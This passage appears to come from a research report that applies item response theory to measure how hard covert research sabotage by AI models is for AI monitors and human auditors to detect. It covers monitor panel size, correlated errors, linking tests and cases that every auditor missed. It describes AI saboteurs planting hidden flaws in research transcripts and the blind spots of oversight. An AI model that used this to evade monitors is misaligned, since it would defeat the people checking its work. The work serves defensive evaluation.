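| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% |

People were barely better than guessing, with a 95% interval for their AUROC of 0.37 to 0.77. When they flagged every transcript they thought had at least a 54% chance of sabotage, they caught 51% of the sabotage with a false-positive rate of 31%. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the catch rate to 82% and the false-positive rate to 73%. The three AI models were probably better at identifying mechanisms, but the intervals for their advantage over people all include zero.

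The results also depended on which experiments were included. Shenoy and colleagues had developed the AI prompts on the first four experiments, so they repeated the analysis without those four. People's AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while Fable 5.1's rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The remaining transcripts were harder for people and easier for Fable 5.1, as would happen if difficulty depended partly on who or what was reviewing the transcript. With only 14 transcripts left, these changes could also be due to chance.

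More capable AI models tended to be better auditors. Across the nine models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability, correlated at 0.84 with the share of mechanisms identified and at 0.59 with AUROC. This fits a common ability θ fairly well, at least for finding the mechanisms. But the sample is very small and the models are related, and some that were relatively good at finding mechanisms were poor at telling sabotaged transcripts from benign ones.

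### Mechanisms that were hard for everyone

The mechanisms provide better evidence about difficulty than the AUROC does, because several auditors had a chance to find each one. People at least partly identified a mechanism in 26% of their chances. Only a few people saw each mechanism, so if all 33 had been equally hard, about 8 would have been missed by everyone by chance. The actual number was 16. Only two mechanisms were at least partly identified by everyone who saw them. Some mechanisms were therefore much harder for people than others.

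The AI reports, 18 for each sabotaged transcript, don't change this picture much. Even if every report, human or AI, had only a 10% chance of fully identifying each mechanism, no report would have fully identified about 3 of the 33. The actual number was 13, including five major mechanisms that no person or AI model identified even partly. Two of those five come from nearly identical transcripts and should count as one.

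This is the best evidence so far that sabotage can be hard for many different auditors at once. It may overstate the case somewhat because the reports weren't independent. Most people working on a transcript had read the same Opus 4.8 audits, and two reports from the same model will miss similar things. The 13 mechanisms may also be easy for some auditor that nobody tried. Shenoy and colleagues point out that AI auditors able to run experiments might do better.

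GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two mechanisms that no person had identified even partly, and Astra and Fable 5.1 both fully identified a third such mechanism. People fully identified one mechanism that no AI model identified even partly.

The mechanisms found only by AI are weak evidence of a difficulty specific to people. If each person has a 20% chance of finding a mechanism, five people will all miss it about a third of the time. The mechanism found only by people is a bit stronger as evidence of a difficulty specific to AI, because 18 AI reports missed it. The Opus 4.8 audits had also fully identified one of Sol's two finds, so most people auditing that transcript would have had the right answer in front of them, yet none included it in their final guesses. They may have read it and not believed it, in which case they misjudged the evidence rather than failing to find it.

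### What a second auditor adds

Pooling reports can show how much auditors' findings overlap. Shenoy and colleagues combined reports by giving each mechanism the best grade it received in any of them. The table scores pairs of reports this way on the 17 major mechanisms, with half credit for partial identification. The last column, calculated from the reports' separate scores, shows what each pair would score if every mechanism were equally hard and the two reports were independent.

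| Two reports | First alone | Second alone | Together | If equally hard and independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 25.2% | 25.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| A person and Fable 5.1 | 25.2% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Fable 5.1 twice | 44.1% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fable 5.1 and Sol | 44.1% | 44.1% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Sol twice | 44.1% | 44.1% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Astra and Sol | 38.2% | 44.1% | 56.6% | 65.5% |

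Every pair falls short of the last column because auditors tend to find and miss the same mechanisms. The shortfall is about 6 points both for two people and for a person paired with Fable 5.1, so the overlap isn't limited to auditors of the same kind. If people shared many difficulties that Fable 5.1 didn't have, the shortfall should be noticeably larger for two people. But 6 points is only about one mechanism out of 17, so a moderate amount of difficulty specific to people could easily go unnoticed.

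The pairs of AI models don't clearly show the same family pattern as Apollo Research's data. Fable 5.1 and Sol, which come from different companies, did hardly better together than Fable 5.1 alone with two prompts. Astra and Sol, both from OpenAI, did as well as that pair. Pairing Sol with a different model improved results, whichever company made that model.

Pooling all the human reports on each transcript raised the score across all 33 mechanisms from 21.9% to 47.0%. If the mechanisms had been equally hard and the reports independent, the pooled score would have been about two-thirds. Dividing the same total time among more people also helped. Three 30-minute reports together identified 39.0% of the major mechanisms, while one 90-minute report identified 25.2%.

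A real review team would gain less than this, because pooling assumes that someone can pick out the correct guesses. People made 64 guesses about sabotaged transcripts that matched a planted mechanism and 195 that did not. Their median confidence was 30% in the matching guesses and 20% in the others, so confidence was little help in telling them apart.

The study also shows that severity is a poor substitute for difficulty. Three AI models judged how far each sabotaged report's conclusions departed from those of the honest version. Their judgments had almost no correlation with how suspicious people were of the transcript (0.10), and only a modest one with how many major mechanisms people found (0.32). Neither figure is precise, since there were only 12 transcripts, but more damaging sabotage was not reliably easier to catch.

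### Whether people and models struggle with the same cases

Shenoy and colleagues had too few transcripts to say how closely a transcript's difficulty for humans matches its difficulty for AI monitors. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares humans and AI on a much larger scale, but for a different task. Eight people and 17 language models each rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

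Cong and colleagues estimated the quality of each summary with two many-facet Rasch models, one fitted to the human ratings and one to the AI ratings. They then calculated how far the ratings were from each model's predictions, and called the average gap the residual hardness. For example, if a model predicts that three equally severe judges will give a summary a 4 for coherence, and they give it a 2, a 4 and a 5, the gaps are 2, 0 and 1, so the residual hardness is 1.

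| | Correlation between people and AI models |
| --- | --- |
| Estimated quality of a summary | 0.37 |
| Residual hardness of a summary | 0.28 |
| Residual hardness of a summary on one dimension | 0.15 |

People and AI models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, but very little about which were hard to judge. When Cong and colleagues kept only the better judges (the three human experts and the seven largest AI models), the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for residual hardness on a single dimension was still only 0.09.

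The mismatch depended partly on which quality was being rated. Cong and colleagues called a rating hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of judges. Of the ratings for consistency with the article, 75% were hard for the AI models and 51% were hard for people. Of the coherence ratings, 35% were hard for the AI models and 57% were hard for people. The two groups had almost the same percentages for relevance and fluency.

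These results suggest that a substantial part of hardness is specific to humans, but they are weaker evidence against a shared scale of sabotage difficulty than they appear. Residual hardness measures how unpredictable the ratings are, not how often they are wrong. If all the judges overrate a summary on every dimension, fitting the Rasch model just yields a high estimate of the summary's quality. A sabotage transcript that every monitor confidently missed could likewise have a low residual hardness and a very high difficulty b. An average over eight people, or three, is also noisy, and noise would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same cases. The 17 models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and would make a weak panel of monitors today.

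The method would still be worth using on sabotage, to check whether difficulties estimated from AI monitors also apply to the people who review the monitors' flags. Shenoy and colleagues' data weakly suggest that many of the hardest cases are hard for both, but Cong and colleagues' results suggest that monitors and people may rank the other cases differently.

### Predicting difficulty from the transcript

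If difficulty is a property of the sample, it might be possible to estimate it from the transcript without running a panel. Shenoy and colleagues also tested this. After finishing each sabotaged transcript, the saboteur rated from 0 to 4 how easy it would be to catch. Nine AI models made similar forecasts after reading the transcript and a description of what was wrong with it.

The table compares the forecasts with how much auditors found in 11 transcripts, counting major mechanisms three times as much as minor ones. The last column gives each model's own score as an auditor.

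| Forecaster | Correlation with human results | Correlation with AI results | Major mechanisms it identified as an auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The saboteur | 0.53 | 0.59 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.58 | 0.29 | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.00 | 44.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 44.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 26.5% |
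| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | −0.14 | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 22.1% |

The saboteur's ratings correlated moderately with the results of both kinds of auditor (0.53 and 0.59). These correlations don't show that people and AI models find the same transcripts hard. The two sets of results could be unrelated to each other, because the ratings may pick up a different part of each.

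Sonnet 5 made the best forecasts, although as an auditor it identified the fewest major mechanisms of the nine. However, 11 transcripts are far too few to rank forecasters. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.53 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value from about −0.10 to 0.86, and the best of nine forecasters will look good partly by luck. If the ranking is real, perhaps a model that struggles to find sabotage has a better sense of what other auditors will miss.

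The ratings did pick out some very hard cases. The saboteur rated two attacks 0.7 or less, counting the nearly identical transcripts as one, and no person or AI model identified any mechanism in either, even partly. However, people were no less suspicious of these transcripts. Their AUROC was 0.75 on the two attacks, compared with 0.59 on all the rated ones. The 0.75 is very uncertain, but it suggests that a transcript can be hard to diagnose without being hard to flag. Researchers should therefore specify which of the two tasks a difficulty estimate describes.

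Research on exams has much larger samples. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam that have official IRT difficulties. They tried up to eight prompts for each model. The best rank correlation with the official difficulties for a model's recommended prompt was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models underestimated the questions' difficulty, with OpenAI's o3 rating them about 3 points too low on a 10-point scale.

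The errors were so large that giving every question the average difficulty would have been more accurate than any of the models, although it would not show which questions were harder. Adding a constant to a model's ratings fixes much of the underestimation but doesn't change the ranking. Testers who want to rank attack samples should therefore check the correlation, because a forecaster can get a small average error by giving every sample a middling score.

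Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that more capable models can be worse at judging how difficult questions are. They asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions, GPT-5.4 labelled 5% correctly, and GPT-5 labelled none correctly, rating most of them easy. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be a "curse of knowledge", where a model that finds everything easy can't tell what students will struggle with.

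GPT-5's labels still partly followed the true order of the levels, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In a separate test, telling it to respond as a weak student raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same instruction did little for most other models. Brant and colleagues also named the student's country in the prompt to change the population, and found only small and inconsistent shifts.

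Forecasts of sabotage difficulty could easily have the same problem. The AI forecasters in Shenoy and colleagues' study already had information about what was wrong with each transcript, and sabotage tends to look more obvious to someone who knows where it is. A forecaster that rates everything as easy to catch might still rank the transcripts usefully, but its ratings would need to be calibrated against real verdicts before they could be used as values of b.

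Small models trained on labelled examples did slightly better than prompted models. Wang and colleagues got their best agreement, 0.63, by training ConvBERT, an older and much smaller language model, on about a thousand questions with known difficulty. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could partly predict, from the text, which summaries would be easy for people but hard for AI judges. No comparable training set exists for sabotage, because building one would first require difficulty estimates for many transcripts.

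As Wang and colleagues point out, difficulty depends on the test-takers as well as the question, so there is also a limit to what any reader could predict from the text. Anyone forecasting difficulty from the transcript alone has to assume some population of monitors, and the forecast will be wrong if the real monitors are much stronger or receive different information.

Exam boards want forecasts of question difficulty because trying out new questions on students is slow and expensive. Monitors are much cheaper to test. In Apollo Research's comparison, Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.04 per score and Opus 4.8 about $0.42, so a developer can usually run the panel of monitors instead of forecasting its results. Forecasts could save much more time with human auditors, whose 104 audits took up to 156 hours of active work. Developers could use forecasts to choose which transcripts people should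 audit, then estimate difficulty from the audit results.

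## How many monitors are needed and how separate tests are joined

Apollo Research had 16 models score every transcript, and Shenoy and colleagues had three to six people audit each of theirs. Panels of that size are usually enough to distinguish a blatant attack from a subtle one, but not to measure a single sample's difficulty very precisely.

### The error in one difficulty estimate

Suppose four monitors with abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2 read a sample with a difficulty of 0.5. The table shows each monitor's probability P of catching the sabotage under the Rasch model, and the product P(1 − P).

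| Monitor's ability θ | P | P(1 − P) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.149 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.149 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.768 |

The model expects two catches, but the actual number varies by chance. Each monitor adds P(1 − P) to the variance, so the standard deviation is √0.768, or 0.88 catches. P(1 − P) is also the rate at which a monitor's chance of a catch falls as b rises, so the expected number of catches falls by 0.768 per logit. A typical chance error of 0.88 catches therefore moves the estimated difficulty by 0.88/0.768, or 1.14 logits. In general,

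standard error of b = 1 / √ΣP(1 − P)

The sum under the root is the Fisher information. Sixteen monitors with the same spread of abilities provide four times the information, which gives a standard error of 0.57 logits, and sixty-four monitors reduce it to 0.29. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, errors in item estimates also fell roughly as 1/√N between 100 and 1,000 models.

With 16 monitors, a 95% interval for one sample's difficulty extends about 1.1 logits in each direction. The gap in difficulty between two samples has a standard error of 0.81, so a gap of one logit could easily be noise. With 64 monitors, the standard error falls to 0.40, and a one-logit gap is probably a real difference. These figures assume the monitors' abilities are known, which is a close approximation if each monitor has processed a couple of hundred samples.

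Averages over many samples are much more precise than estimates for single samples. If the errors are independent, the mean difficulty of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.06 with 16 monitors. A developer who wants to know whether this year's attacks are harder than last year's can therefore use a much smaller panel than one who publishes a grade for every sample.

Monitors whose ability is far from b add very little information about it, because their verdict is almost certain in advance. The last column below shows how many monitors would be needed for a standard error of 0.5 if all of them were that far from b.

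| Distance between θ and b | Chance of the likelier verdict | Information per monitor | Monitors needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 227 |

A panel for a varied set of samples therefore needs monitors of widely varying ability, including some weak ones. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which covers the use of language models as stand-ins for students, warns that difficulty estimates become unreliable when the stand-ins are too alike in ability. The problem is worst for easy questions, which nearly all the stand-ins answer correctly. A panel of only the newest monitors would have the same problem with easy attacks.

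The number of monitors needed also depends on the sample's discrimination, a. In the two-parameter model, the information about difficulty, b, is a²P(1 − P), so a sample with a discrimination of 0.5 needs four times as many monitors as one with a discrimination of 1 for the same precision, even if testers already know the discrimination.

### Related monitors count for less

The formula assumes that monitors err independently. Let r be the correlation between two monitors' errors on the same sample, where an error is a departure from what their abilities and the sample's general difficulty predict. If every pair in a panel of k monitors has the same r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single monitor. The panel is therefore worth

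k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent monitors. For sixteen monitors with an error correlation of 0.6, this is 16/10, or 1.6. An IRT program would still report a standard error of 0.57 logits for the earlier sample, but the real one would be about 1.8.

Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. Adding monitors from new families helps more. If the sixteen monitors came from four families, with a correlation of 0.6 within each family and none between them, they would be equivalent to 5.7 independent monitors.

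Nobody has measured r for sabotage verdicts on a large panel. Apollo Research found that the errors of some Claude models correlated at up to 0.78, although mistakes in the reference labels probably inflated that figure. If all the monitors come from one family, testers can't estimate r, because they can't distinguish an error the whole family shares from a transcript that is hard to judge.

Takayama and Shimizu's standard errors assume that different models are independent, but the paper warns that related models can break this assumption. Running one monitor many times is an extreme case of this problem.

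### Samples that every monitor misses

Suppose all sixteen monitors miss a sample. Its estimated difficulty then runs to infinity.

The data do give a lower bound on the sample's difficulty, b. If b were 2.6, sixteen independent monitors with the earlier spread of abilities would all miss the sample only 5% of the time. If b were lower, they would all miss it even less often, so testers can say with 95% confidence that b is at least 2.6.

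| Panel that missed the sample | Lower bound on b |
| --- | --- |
| 4 monitors | 0.7 |
| 16 monitors | 2.6 |
| 16 monitors and one with an ability of 5 | 3.5 |
| 32 monitors | 3.3 |
| 64 monitors | 4.1 |

One very strong monitor raises the bound more than sixteen extra ordinary ones do. Monitors with correlated errors raise it much less than independent ones. If the errors of the sixteen are so correlated that they are equivalent to only 1.6 independent monitors, the bound falls to roughly −1.1, and the sample might not be hard at all.

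Many programs avoid infinite estimates by using a prior, an assumption made before seeing the verdicts about how difficulties are distributed. Sun and colleagues assume a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under that prior, the most probable difficulty for a sample that all sixteen monitors missed is 2.6. It rises to 3.8 with a standard deviation of 2 and to 4.5 with a standard deviation of 3. The verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the estimates differ only because of the prior. The prior would matter much less for a sample that half of the monitors caught.

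Leaving these samples out is also common. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) dropped prompts on which the models hardly differed. This is sensible for ranking models, but testers of monitors should separately list the samples that every monitor missed, with their lower bounds on difficulty. If they report a single number, they should also state the prior they used.

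If every monitor misses a sample at a false-positive rate of 1%, evaluators can also try 5%, where some monitors may catch it. A catch would show that the sample is not completely invisible. Evaluators can also tell the monitors which file to look at. If the monitors still miss the sabotage, they may lack the knowledge to recognise it, and if they catch it, the trouble was probably in finding it. Neither result gives a value of b on the original scale, because the conditions have changed.

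### What is known about small panels

Exam boards usually have far more test-takers than AI developers have monitors. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites a general recommendation of 500 test-takers for the two-parameter model and 1,000 if the model also includes guessing. In the paper's own simulations, estimates were inaccurate with fewer than 100 test-takers, and with 100 they were accurate enough only under some conditions.

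Discrimination is especially hard to estimate with a small panel. If every monitor above a certain ability catches a sample and every monitor below it misses, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated discrimination, a, is infinite. With the four monitors described earlier and a sample of difficulty 0.5, this happens by chance 57% of the time, even though the true discrimination is 1. With sixteen monitors, it still happens about 6% of the time.

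To measure how much this matters, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models randomly into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second half, and repeated the procedure for ten random splits.

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
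| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The priors pulled extreme values towards the middle, which removed much of the luck that had put those items at the top. Each half had at most 96 models, which is more than most developers could assemble as monitors. A tester who uses a panel of 20 monitors and no priors to pick the "most informative" attack samples should therefore expect many of them to be less informative than they seemed.

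Sun and colleagues make the best case for a small panel. For most of their 25 benchmarks, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. The 12 models had between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 32 times on four small sets of maths problems and 4 or 8 times on the rest. Sun and colleagues then removed one model at a time and estimated the questions' difficulties again. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals, and the researchers concluded that 12 models were enough.

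This test is much weaker than it looks, because each new estimate shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. Even if the models had no difficulty in common, so that each question's difficulty was the average of 12 unrelated numbers, removing one number would still give a correlation of √(11/12), or 0.96. The same approximation can predict how well the difficulties would agree with those from 12 new models of the same kind. It predicts a correlation of only about 0.4 for a set of logic puzzles, where the average correlation in the test was 0.972, and 0.97 for the 2024 AIME, a maths contest, where the average was 0.9985. So 12 well-chosen models may be enough for some sets of questions and far too few for others. Comparing two panels with no models in common would settle which sets need more.

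The repeated runs don't solve this. The fit treats 32 runs of 12 models as 384 independent trials, so it understates the error if some questions are unusually hard for particular models. Monitor panels should still cover the whole range of ability, as these models do.

The evidence is also somewhat mixed on how complex a model a small panel can support. The Rasch model had a better Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, than the two-parameter model on 21 of Sun and colleagues' 25 benchmarks and on seven of the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' other tests clearly rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations. Both results can hold, because discriminations can differ even when there is too little data to estimate them. With a few dozen monitors, testers should use either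 the Rasch model or a two-parameter model with a fairly strong prior on discrimination.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models under 18,000 simulated conditions, based on results from six benchmarks. Traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. A panel of monitors is likely to be small and to have abilities that do not follow a bell curve.

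Testers can run their own simulation to see whether a panel is large enough. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* describes the usual procedure:

1. Fit the model to the real verdicts.
2. Treat the fitted abilities and difficulties as the truth, and use them to generate a new table of catches and misses.
3. Fit the model again to the generated table.
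4. Compare the new difficulties with those that generated the table, and repeat many times.

The panel is too small if the simulation doesn't recover the transcript difficulties it was given. The panel may still be too small even when the simulation recovers them, because simulated monitors are independent unless the tester makes them resemble each other as related monitors do.

### Joining two panels with shared samples

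Two developers may test different monitors on different attacks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) shows that average scores can rank systems wrongly when the systems are tested on different items that vary a lot in difficulty. IRT can correct for this, but only if something connects the tests.

Suppose two developers each have a panel of 64 independent monitors and set the average ability of their own panel to zero. Their test sets share five attack samples, which serve as anchors.

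| Anchor | Difficulty from panel 1 | Difficulty from panel 2 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.34 | −0.46 | 0.80 |

The anchor transcripts are identical, so if they are equally hard for both kinds of monitor, the gap means that panel 2 is about 0.8 logits better on average. To put everything on panel 1's scale, the developers add 0.8 to every difficulty and ability from panel 2. A sample that only panel 2 read, with a difficulty of 0.6, becomes 1.4, so it is harder than a sample at 1.1 from panel 1.

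The individual gaps vary from 0.3 to 1.3, which is about what chance would produce with panels of this size. Their average has a standard error of about 0.2. Unlike an error in a single difficulty, an error in this average moves every linked sample in the same direction, so adding non-anchor samples doesn't reduce it. A single bad anchor can also change the estimated shift a lot. If anchor 5 had leaked into the training data of panel 2's monitors and its difficulty for that panel had fallen by 2 logits, the estimated shift would be 1.2 instead of 0.8.

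With the two-parameter model, the panels' units can differ as well as their zero points. The conversion then becomes

difficulty on scale 1 = A × (difficulty on scale 2) + B

A simple way to find A is to divide the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on scale 1 by their standard deviation on scale 2. B is then the number that makes the anchors' average difficulties match. In the example, A is 1.02, so the simple shift of 0.8 is good enough.

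Five anchors are probably too few in practice. Weber and colleagues describe an earlier study of tests with 45 unshared questions, in which sets of 10 to 30 anchors worked well but a set of five did not. In their own simulations, anchors with high discrimination and little guessing gave much better results, while the choice between five methods of calculating A and B made little difference. For monitors, these results favour using anchors that clearly separate strong monitors from weak ones and keeping the false-positive rate low, so that fewer catches are due to luck.

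Developers can also join tests in a chain. If panel 2 is 0.8 logits better than panel 1, and panel 3 is 0.5 better than panel 2, then panel 3 is 1.3 better than panel 1. No single set of anchors has to appear in every test, which limits the harm if some anchors leak. But errors accumulate with each link, so four links with independent standard errors of 0.2 each have a combined standard error of 0.4.

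It is often best to avoid linking by running every monitor on every sample. Developers can usually do this, whereas students get tired and drop out if a test is too long. Linking is necessary when companies can't share most of their transcripts, when an old monitor is no longer available, or when people do the auditing.

Shared monitors can also connect two tests, provided the monitors stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one model accessed over the internet, under an unchanged name, gave different results than it had two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark. Ordinary variation would have produced differences on about 2%. A developer who uses such a model as the link should first rerun it on some old samples to check that it hasn't changed.

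### Adaptive testing

When samples have known difficulties, a new monitor doesn't need to read all of them. A sample gives the most information about a monitor when the two are close on the scale, just as a monitor gives the most information about a sample. Computerised adaptive testing therefore chooses each sample based on the results so far:

1. Start with an estimated ability of 0 and run the monitor on the sample with the most information at that point. If all discriminations are 1, this is a sample with a difficulty near 0.
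2. Update the estimate. With a standard bell-curve prior, a catch raises it to 0.4.
3. Choose a sample with a difficulty near 0.4. Another catch raises the estimate to 0.7, while a miss lowers it to 0.1.
4. Continue until the standard error is small enough.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that two methods for shortening general benchmarks, tinyBenchmarks and metabench (2025), kept only 1–3% of the questions, and that the adaptive method Fluid Benchmarking (2025) achieved a similar reduction. In their own 2026 tests on eight safety benchmarks, they could estimate a model's full score on three of them with 18–34% less error using about ten adaptively chosen prompts than using ten random ones. Ten prompts is 97–99% fewer than the whole benchmark. With 50 prompts, random selection was at least as good on five of the eight benchmarks.

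Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking, which chooses prompts adaptively, to six safety benchmarks. They looked for the smallest number of prompts that gave a ranking of ten new models with a 0.90 rank correlation to the full benchmark's ranking. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts were enough, a reduction of 99.9%, and the reductions on the other benchmarks were at least 80%. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts while Fluid Benchmarking had not reached it with 3,000.

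Adaptive testing would save less for monitors, because testers also have to run each monitor on many benign transcripts to set a threshold, and adaptive testing doesn't reduce that number. If a test has 200 attack samples and 2,000 benign transcripts, using only ten attacks saves 190 of 2,200 runs, or about 9%. The method would be more useful when each attack sample is expensive to review, as with human auditors, or when developers test many versions of a monitor whose threshold they have already set.

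Adaptive testing also relies heavily on the samples with the highest estimated discrimination, whose estimates are the most likely to be inflated by chance. It uses these samples repeatedly, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, notes that a question no longer measures what it did once it has circulated among candidates. Exam boards limit this by giving a question only some of the times it is selected. Developers of monitors could do the same, and keep part of the attack set private.

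To estimate how hard a new sample is to detect, a developer can start with a monitor of medium ability, move to a stronger one after a miss or a weaker one after a catch, and stop when the estimate is precise enough. This would save some expensive runs, but the developer would probably run out of unrelated monitors before reaching that precision.

### When stronger monitors arrive

If the Rasch model holds, a stronger monitor catches more samples without changing how difficult any sample is. The published difficulties will still fall if a developer sets a stronger panel's average ability to zero, but the developer can undo the shift by using the old samples as anchors. It is better to fix the zero point once and place new monitors on the existing scale.

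Old samples become less useful for comparing new monitors. Measuring a monitor with an ability of 3 to within half a logit takes about 57 samples with a difficulty of 0.5, but only 16 with a difficulty of 3. Spagliardi and colleagues saw something similar on a set of 1,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers, where 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%. IRT still spread those 67 models over almost five logits, but the differences among the top models came from a few prompts.

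Stronger monitors add the most information about samples that earlier monitors couldn't catch. Once some of the stronger monitors catch such a sample, developers can replace a lower bound of 2.6 on its difficulty with an estimate. Stronger monitors add almost no information about easy samples, so developers should keep the old monitors' results in the data.

The samples' order of difficulty may also change. Suppose most of the old samples are 2 logits easier for new monitors, but three are no easier. Those three are now much harder than the rest, perhaps because they require knowledge that general improvements in the models did not supply. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models tested, not intrinsic to the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results do not show that the same items will stay informative for future models. Developers should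 therefore rerun a varied set of old samples with each new generation of monitors and check which ones changed in difficulty by more or less than the average.

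## Samples chosen because one monitor missed them

A developer who wants a harder test can keep only the attack samples that its current monitor missed. The new set will usually be harder for other monitors too, but by less than the first monitor's results suggest. The first monitor missed some of the samples by chance and others because of a weakness that other monitors don't have.

### What one monitor's result predicts

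Take monitor A's suspicion scores for a large pool of attack samples, reverse them so that a higher number means harder to detect, and rescale them to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each sample's measured difficulty for A then has three parts:

measured difficulty = shared part + part specific to A + noise

A sample's measured difficulty can be split into the transcript, interaction and noise terms of generalizability theory. Suppose these terms are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a sample measures 2 units above average, each term contributes in proportion to its variance, so on average 1 unit comes from the transcript, 0.6 from the interaction and 0.4 from noise.

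| Part | Variance | Expected share of the 2 units | Remains when A scores it again | Remains when monitor B scores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Specific to A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

B is an unrelated monitor. Its own weaknesses and noise are as likely to make the sample easier to detect as harder, so their effects average to zero.

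This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton first described in the heights of parents and children. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which both generations average 68.2 inches and their heights correlate at 0.5. Parents who are 70.2 inches tall, one standard deviation above average, have children who average 69.6 inches, half a standard deviation above. Likewise, the second measurement of an attack sample can be less extreme than the first without any change to the sample.

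The same thing happens with catches and misses. Suppose A and B each miss the 20% of samples that look hardest to them. With the variances above, A will miss about 65% of the samples it originally missed on a second run, and B will miss about 44% of those same samples. They are harder than average for B, which misses only 20% of the whole pool, but reporting that A caught none of them would greatly exaggerate how hard they are.

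Rerunning monitor A removes only the noise in its scores. If a sample's difficulty averages 2 units above the mean over very many runs of A, it should stay at 2 for A, but its expected difficulty for monitor B is only 1.25 units above the mean. Selecting samples with several monitors works better. If four unrelated monitors each score a sample once and their scores average 2 units above the mean, its expected difficulty for a fifth unrelated monitor is 1.6 units above the mean.

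These predictions also depend on the group a sample is compared with. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to an essay on statistical errors, stresses that regression to the mean describes groups, so whether an individual is expected to move up or down depends on the group chosen. Suppose the shared part makes up 20% of the variance within each type of attack. A sample that measures 2 then has an expected difficulty for B of 1.2 if its type averages 1, but 0.4 if its type averages 0. Testers should use the average of the sample's own type when they know it.

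### Picking samples and altering them

The calculation works for samples picked from a fixed pool if the testers estimated the variances on that pool and chose the samples using only A's scores. Choosing this way changes how many hard samples the test contains, but not what the hard samples are like.

Testers can then correct for the selection by weighting the easy and hard results by their shares of the original pool. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of easy samples and 40% of hard ones. It catches 65% on a test with equal numbers of each. If the original pool was 80% easy, the monitor's catch rate on that pool is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

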